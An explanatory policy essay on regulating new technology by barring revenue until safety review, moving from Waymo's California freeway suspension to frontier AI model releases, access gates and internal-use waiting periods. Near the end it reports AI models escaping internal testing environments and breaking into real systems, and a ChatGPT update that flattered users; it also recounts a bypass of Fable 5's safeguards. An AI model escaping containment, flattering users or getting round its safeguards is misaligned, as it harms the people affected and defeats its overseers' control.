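California's DMV, not the CPUC, imposed a partial suspension on Waymo, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that another tried the next day to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's earlier fixes had not kept its cars out of construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

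Waymo said there was no collision on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt. This counts in favour of the DMV's decision, since the DMV acted on near misses instead of waiting for a car to hit a road worker. Waymo had already paused freeway trips in May over the same problem, and in a federal recall report in June it described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. After the DMV's order, Waymo paused driverless freeway trips in every other state where it offered them.

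*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, so the company cannot offer free driverless trips on freeways either. A ban on fares alone would not have addressed the danger to road workers, which is the same when the passenger rides free. Waymo can still charge for trips on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained driver, so it keeps most of its business but has a clear financial reason to fix the fault. To return to freeways without a driver, it must show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, and a published test would make the requirement more useful.

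San Francisco told the CPUC in 2023 that Waymo's cars were driving into construction zones where city employees were working. The CPUC dismissed the city's reports as anecdotes. Waymo's software has changed a great deal since then, and city streets differ from freeways, so the street and freeway problems may have different causes. But the CPUC should have started counting such complaints before it allowed unlimited paid service.

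The CPUC eventually improved its data. A commissioner proposed new reporting duties in May 2023, and in November 2024 the CPUC adopted revised rules that cover stopped vehicles as well as collisions. In the meantime, it approved paid service across San Francisco and then allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles. When it granted permits in August 2023, it sensibly stated that any later requirements would apply to them. Every rule of this kind needs such a clause, because otherwise a company could argue that its original permit exempts it from new duties.

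The DMV's April 2026 rules address the fire chief's complaints more directly. Emergency officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, and police can cite a driverless vehicle for breaking traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If a company ignores an emergency order, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

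Fleet caps are still useful for faults that affect many cars at once. After a power cut stranded robotaxis in December 2025, San Francisco warned in a February 2026 filing of the risks from much larger fleets or a much bigger emergency. A good record per mile gives little reassurance, because a hundred cars that stop together can block far more streets than the same cars stopping on different days. A regulator could raise the cap in steps, requiring the company to pass a drill for a power cut or loss of mobile signal before each increase.

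Expiry dates work only if the regulator is willing to let a permission lapse. The FDA took years to remove Makena, a drug that had failed its trial, which suggests how hard that can be. Separate, shorter permissions for each new area or type of road would be easier to end than one permission for the whole business, because fewer customers would lose service.

Repayment is the least used of these tools for robotaxis, but holding back part of each fare would make it more effective. Suppose a company provides 10,000 trips a day at $20 each, and the regulator holds 10% of the fares until it has received a year of complete safety data. After a year, the company would have $7.3 million at stake, more than three times the total that Cruise paid in government penalties. The regulator would have to start collecting with the first fare, and it should not return the money until it has checked the data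 against police reports.

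## Applying a revenue gate to AI model releases

AI developers have often held back access to new models, and occasionally payment, but usually by their own choice.

### What developers have held back so far

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Every version was free to download, so OpenAI lost no sales by delaying the stronger ones.

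OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted users' feedback. About a million people signed up in five days, and OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. The preview resembled an unpaid stage, but OpenAI had chosen it and needed no regulator's approval to start charging.

By 2026, the main reason for restricting a model was its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to organisations that would use it for defence, but it was free to charge them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also subsidised use by promising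 up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million per organisation if shared equally. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, a listing for its cloud customers, warns that Microsoft will bill their credit cards.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, so much of that evidence probably came from earlier testing. It shows much more about what the model can do for defenders than about what criminals would do with it, because Anthropic had picked partners unlikely to be criminals.

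Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. It now sells vetted security teams and life scientists access to a successor, starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price has fallen by about two-thirds, but customers must still pass vetting.

Anthropic also sells a more restricted version, Fable 5.1, to everyone. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while Mythos answers more of them for vetted users. A developer can therefore restrict particular uses of a model while selling access for the rest, which is impossible under a ban on charging.

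OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Security professionals who verify their identity can use its models for work that the ordinary safeguards would block. They pay for access, although OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

The US government has also cut off access to models already on sale. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to turn off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could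 also find.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then, Anthropic had worked with regulators and built a new classifier to detect and block attempts to exploit the model, Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

Anthropic produced a new safeguard within 18 days while it earned nothing from either model. This fits the idea that a company works faster when its income depends on the result. But the order stopped free and paid use together, so this case cannot show whether a ban on charging alone would have been enough.

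In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily held back models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", meaning its most capable ones. The pause will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers that detect misuse. A separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model leaves the current models on sale, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted.

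| Release | Was access held back? | Was payment held back? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, to the larger versions | No, there was never a price | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No | Yes, for about two months | OpenAI |
| Mythos models, 2026 | Yes, from all but vetted users | No, though credits covered some use | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's cyber programme, 2026 | Yes, from unverified users | No | OpenAI |
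| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, for 18 days | Only because access stopped | US government |
| New Anthropic models, late 2026 | Yes, from the general public | Only because access is on hold | Anthropic |

### What the law says about free use

The European Union's AI Act covers any supply of a model in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A company that launched a free research preview in Europe today would therefore have the same duties as if it charged. For general-purpose models, these duties began in August 2025 and include technical documentation and, for the most capable models, safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

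One part of the Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but only if the developer doesn't earn money from the model. The Act's preamble counts paid technical support and most uses of personal data as earning money. This definition is wider than the one recommended for robotaxis because it can cover a developer's own use of data. It affects which duties apply but doesn't determine when the developer may start charging.

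The Act also lets companies test some high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, in real conditions before the systems go on the market. The authorities must approve the company's testing plan, and participants normally have to give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. A company can also test inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled programme supervised by a national authority. These provisions are the closest European equivalent to a pilot permit, but they do not forbid charging the participants.

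In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone several deadlines. Countries got until August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up their sandboxes. The start date for the main duties for high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The definition of deployment in California's frontier model law, in force since January 2026, also doesn't depend on price. A developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A large developer must publish a safety report by the time it deploys a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

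No leading US federal proposal of 2026 appears to separate free use from sale. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 treats release, sale and other outside access as the same act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts, none of which concerns charging for use: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development.

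According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei would let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but criticises the strategy behind Amodei's essay. A state could therefore add a revenue gate under Amodei's framework, though nobody seems to have proposed one.

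### A possible rule, step by step

A revenue gate for AI models could work as follows.

1. Before anyone outside the company uses a new model, the developer gives the regulator its test results for dangers that the public should not have to discover, such as help with biological weapons.
2. The regulator allows up to 10,000 people to use the model free for 60 days. The model stays on servers that the developer controls.
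3. The developer reports serious incidents within a day. It also reports how many tasks the model has run, by type, so the regulator can calculate rates.
4. The regulator compares the results with a standard it announced in advance, and must decide by a fixed date.
5. If the model passes, the developer may charge for it and admit more users.

The developer would lose very little by serving the test group. Suppose each person uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens a day. At Fable 5.1's listed prices of $10 and $50 per million, each person's usage would be worth $20 a day. Over 60 days, the 10,000 people would use $12 million worth of tokens, which would probably cost the developer less than that to supply.

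Letting the developer charge these people would therefore barely change its incentives. A successful frontier model can earn far more than $12 million in a single day. In step 2, the cap on users blocks nearly all the revenue, and the ban on charging blocks only the remaining $12 million. The earlier argument for a capped paid pilot is stronger for AI because a full release is so much larger than a test group.

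Free access might remove a safeguard, because paying customers leave billing records that can help a developer trace misuse. A regulator that bans payment should require the developer to verify its testers' identities in another way.

The rule also needs a definition of free use that fits AI subscriptions. If a developer gives a new model only to people who already pay $20 a month, it is selling the model even though the price has not changed. Advertising income counts as revenue under the definition recommended earlier, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in free ChatGPT accounts in early 2026. During the unpaid stage, a developer would have to offer the new model outside its paid plans and without advertisements.

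The rule has to define what counts as a new model, because developers release updates often. Fable 5 was on sale by 12 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 became generally available 81 days later. If each version triggered a new 60-day revenue ban, the developer could charge for its newest model for only about three weeks in every twelve. Exempting updates would let a developer avoid the ban by calling every new model an update. The regulator could instead restart the ban only when a version scores well above its predecessor on agreed tests of dangerous abilities.

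### Five difficulties

The cap on users is essential because free use of a model can grow very fast. In five days, ChatGPT gained about as many users as Zoox had riders in nearly a year. Analysts estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, before it had a paid subscription. Zoox had to build cars to expand, but an AI developer can admit more people as fast as it can find computing power. The cap should also limit tasks, because one person can run many copies of a model at once.

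A capped test may still be too small to reveal rare harms. If 10,000 people each run 20 tasks a day, the model completes 12 million tasks in 60 days. If none of those tasks caused a serious incident, the true rate would probably be below one in 4 million, by the rule of three. If the public then ran 100 million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would mean about 25 serious incidents a day.

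Even that calculation holds only if testers behave like later users. Criminals look for weaknesses deliberately, and once one of them finds a way round the safeguards, others can copy it. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, outside companies and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, but officials still objected to a bypass soon after the launch. A test with 10,000 cooperative people could easily miss a bypass like that, so the regulator would also need to pay skilled attackers to look for one.

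The next difficulty is that a developer can profit from a model without selling it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code is not always more useful work, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

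A revenue gate could encourage more internal use. If a developer cannot sell its new model, it needs less of the computing power it had set aside for customers. It could use the spare computing power and the new model to build the next one sooner. A robotaxi company has no comparable use for cars that cannot earn fares.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act indicates that the Act's duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't make them wait before using a model internally.

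Investors also weaken the gate, as they do for robotaxi companies, because they give a company enough money to wait for permission to earn revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market filing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. Its share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

Delay does not necessarily frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its training delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because other news could have moved the price and the delay did not stop any current sales. Anthropic had also already warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions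 could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Downloadable models create a different problem because anyone with a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. When an untested medicine began killing Americans in 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. More than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons, according to *Certified Safe*. A regulator could not recover copied weights at all, so a review after publication would be useless if the model failed it.

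Banning only the developer from charging for a model would not stop others from doing so. If the weights were public, a cloud company could download them and sell access while the developer was still waiting for permission. The rule would have to cover everyone who sells access and forbid publishing the weights until the review was over. The ban on publishing would slow down independent researchers who need to look inside the model, so the regulator should let developers share the weights with some of them under secure conditions.

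Finally, a foreign rival may be free to charge during the unpaid stage. A country can treat domestic and foreign developers equally within its own market, as the AI Act does by covering any company that supplies a model in the EU. But a rival could still earn money elsewhere and spend it on its next model. If the country lets its own developers charge customers abroad during the unpaid stage, they can keep up with the rival, but they lose less revenue while waiting for permission to charge at home. This exception would also be hard to enforce, since a domestic customer could buy access through a foreign office.

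### What a 60-day ban would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would bring in 30% of sales, and a regulator barred the company from charging for it for 60 days:

$185 million × 0.30 × 60 ≈ $3.3 billion

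This estimate of the loss is probably too high, because many customers would keep paying for an older model in the meantime. It is also sensitive to the assumed 30%, for which there is no public figure.

| Share of sales from the new model | Revenue lost if nobody buys an older model instead | Revenue lost if older models replace half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 30% | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
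| 60% | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion |

The cost could be higher because the company's revenue has been rising. More than half of its sales for the first nine months came in the third quarter, although Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth has slowed. The cost could also be higher if some customers sign long contracts with a competitor during the ban and don't return.

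Anthropic could afford to lose $3.3 billion, about 2.5% of the cash it had in October. But it would still have to pay its bills. It has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, or about $190 million a day, slightly more than its daily revenue in the third quarter. A smaller developer with similar commitments in proportion to its size, but less cash, might go out of business while waiting.

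At $55 million a day, finishing a week early would be worth almost $390 million, so even an expensive safety study would be worth doing if it shortened the ban. But a ban that always lasts 60 days gives the developer no reason to hurry or do more than the minimum. To create an incentive, the ban has to end when the developer meets the standard, with 60 days as the expected length and a later deadline for the regulator to decide.

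Penalties would need to be large relative to this hypothetical model's revenue. California's law on frontier models sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which the model would earn in about 26 minutes. The regulator should at least be able to take all the revenue that a developer collected during the ban, and then add a fine.

### Restricting internal use

Amodei proposes a different kind of delay, in which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. This is meant to keep *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, from becoming too fast for people to control.

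Amodei's proposal restricts internal use of a new model but not sales, whereas a revenue gate does the reverse. Under his proposal, a company could in principle sell the model on the day training finished and lose none of the $3.3 billion, but its researchers would have to keep using an older model. Under a revenue gate, the researchers could use the new model immediately.

| Rule | May the developer use the model for AI research? | May the public use it? | May the developer charge? |
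|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue gate with a cap | Yes | A limited group | No |
| Access gate | Yes | No, or only approved users | Yes, any approved users |
| Internal waiting period | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The commitment covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models," as quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström considers 14 days far too short. The Straits Times interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure, though Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

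Even the full waiting period might gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reasoning is sound.

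By the same reasoning, using the new model internally could offset some of the revenue lost to a gate. Suppose 60 days of research with the model brought its successor forward by 10 days, and the successor also earned $55 million a day. The developer would gain $550 million, about a sixth of the $3.3 billion it lost. A ban on charging would cost the developer less if AI sped up its research more.

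Anthropic's commitment has another gap, because it covers only the company's own research. If Anthropic sold a new model during the 14 days, a competitor could use that model to improve its own. A law would need to bind customers too, or delay sales to other AI developers. Internal use is also harder to check than sales, which leave invoices. Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could check which models its researchers use.

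Anthropic's incentives make outside checks important. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The filing also suggested that the company would not slow down alone. Anthropic's later decisions to delay training and adopt the 14-day wait go somewhat further than the filing did, but it can reverse both at any time.

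### Choosing what to hold back

The best argument for an AI revenue gate is that it would reduce the commercial pressure that makes developers rush. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom on safety. If no developer could charge for a new model until it passed a review, developers would gain less from launching first and more from being first to produce good evidence. Regulators could also enforce the gate using ordinary financial records.

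A revenue gate would also let the public benefit from a model while the review continued. Some harms appear only when many people use a model in ordinary life. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively, a fault that pre-release tests had not caught but wide use made obvious. The update went to both paying and non-paying users, so the case supports learning from use but does not show that the use has to be free.

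For the most serious dangers, the case for restricting access is much stronger than the case for restricting revenue. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers can do the same damage with a free model as with a paid one, and may find the free one easier to get. Limiting the model to vetted users, or blocking dangerous requests for everyone else, reduces the risk directly. A developer can do this and still charge for the model, as the Mythos programme shows.

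An access gate lets the developer or the government choose who benefits, and they tend to choose large companies before small ones. Security teams outside the first group of partners had to wait while those partners used Mythos Preview to protect their own software. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by publishing the criteria for access and reserving places for small organisations, but could not remove it without giving up the restriction.

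Neither a revenue gate nor an access gate addresses the dangers a model poses inside the company. In the summer of 2026, according to Johnson, models from several developers escaped from internal testing environments, and some broke into real computer systems. A regulator worried about such incidents, or about AI that builds its own successors, needs rules that begin during training and cover internal use. Amodei's waiting period is one such rule, but it restricts only AI research and would not stop a model from escaping while employees used it for something else.

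A regulator that wants evidence about a powerful new model should therefore start with tests inside the company, then allow a capped group of users and let the developer charge them. It could add a ban on earning revenue later, once the model has passed its tests for dangerous abilities and the remaining questions concern ordinary use by many people. The ban would suit a companion chatbot or a tutor for children better than a model that can break into computers. The developer could offer the chatbot or tutor widely, but could not charge for it or run advertisements until it met a published standard for harms such as excessive flattery or emotional dependence.
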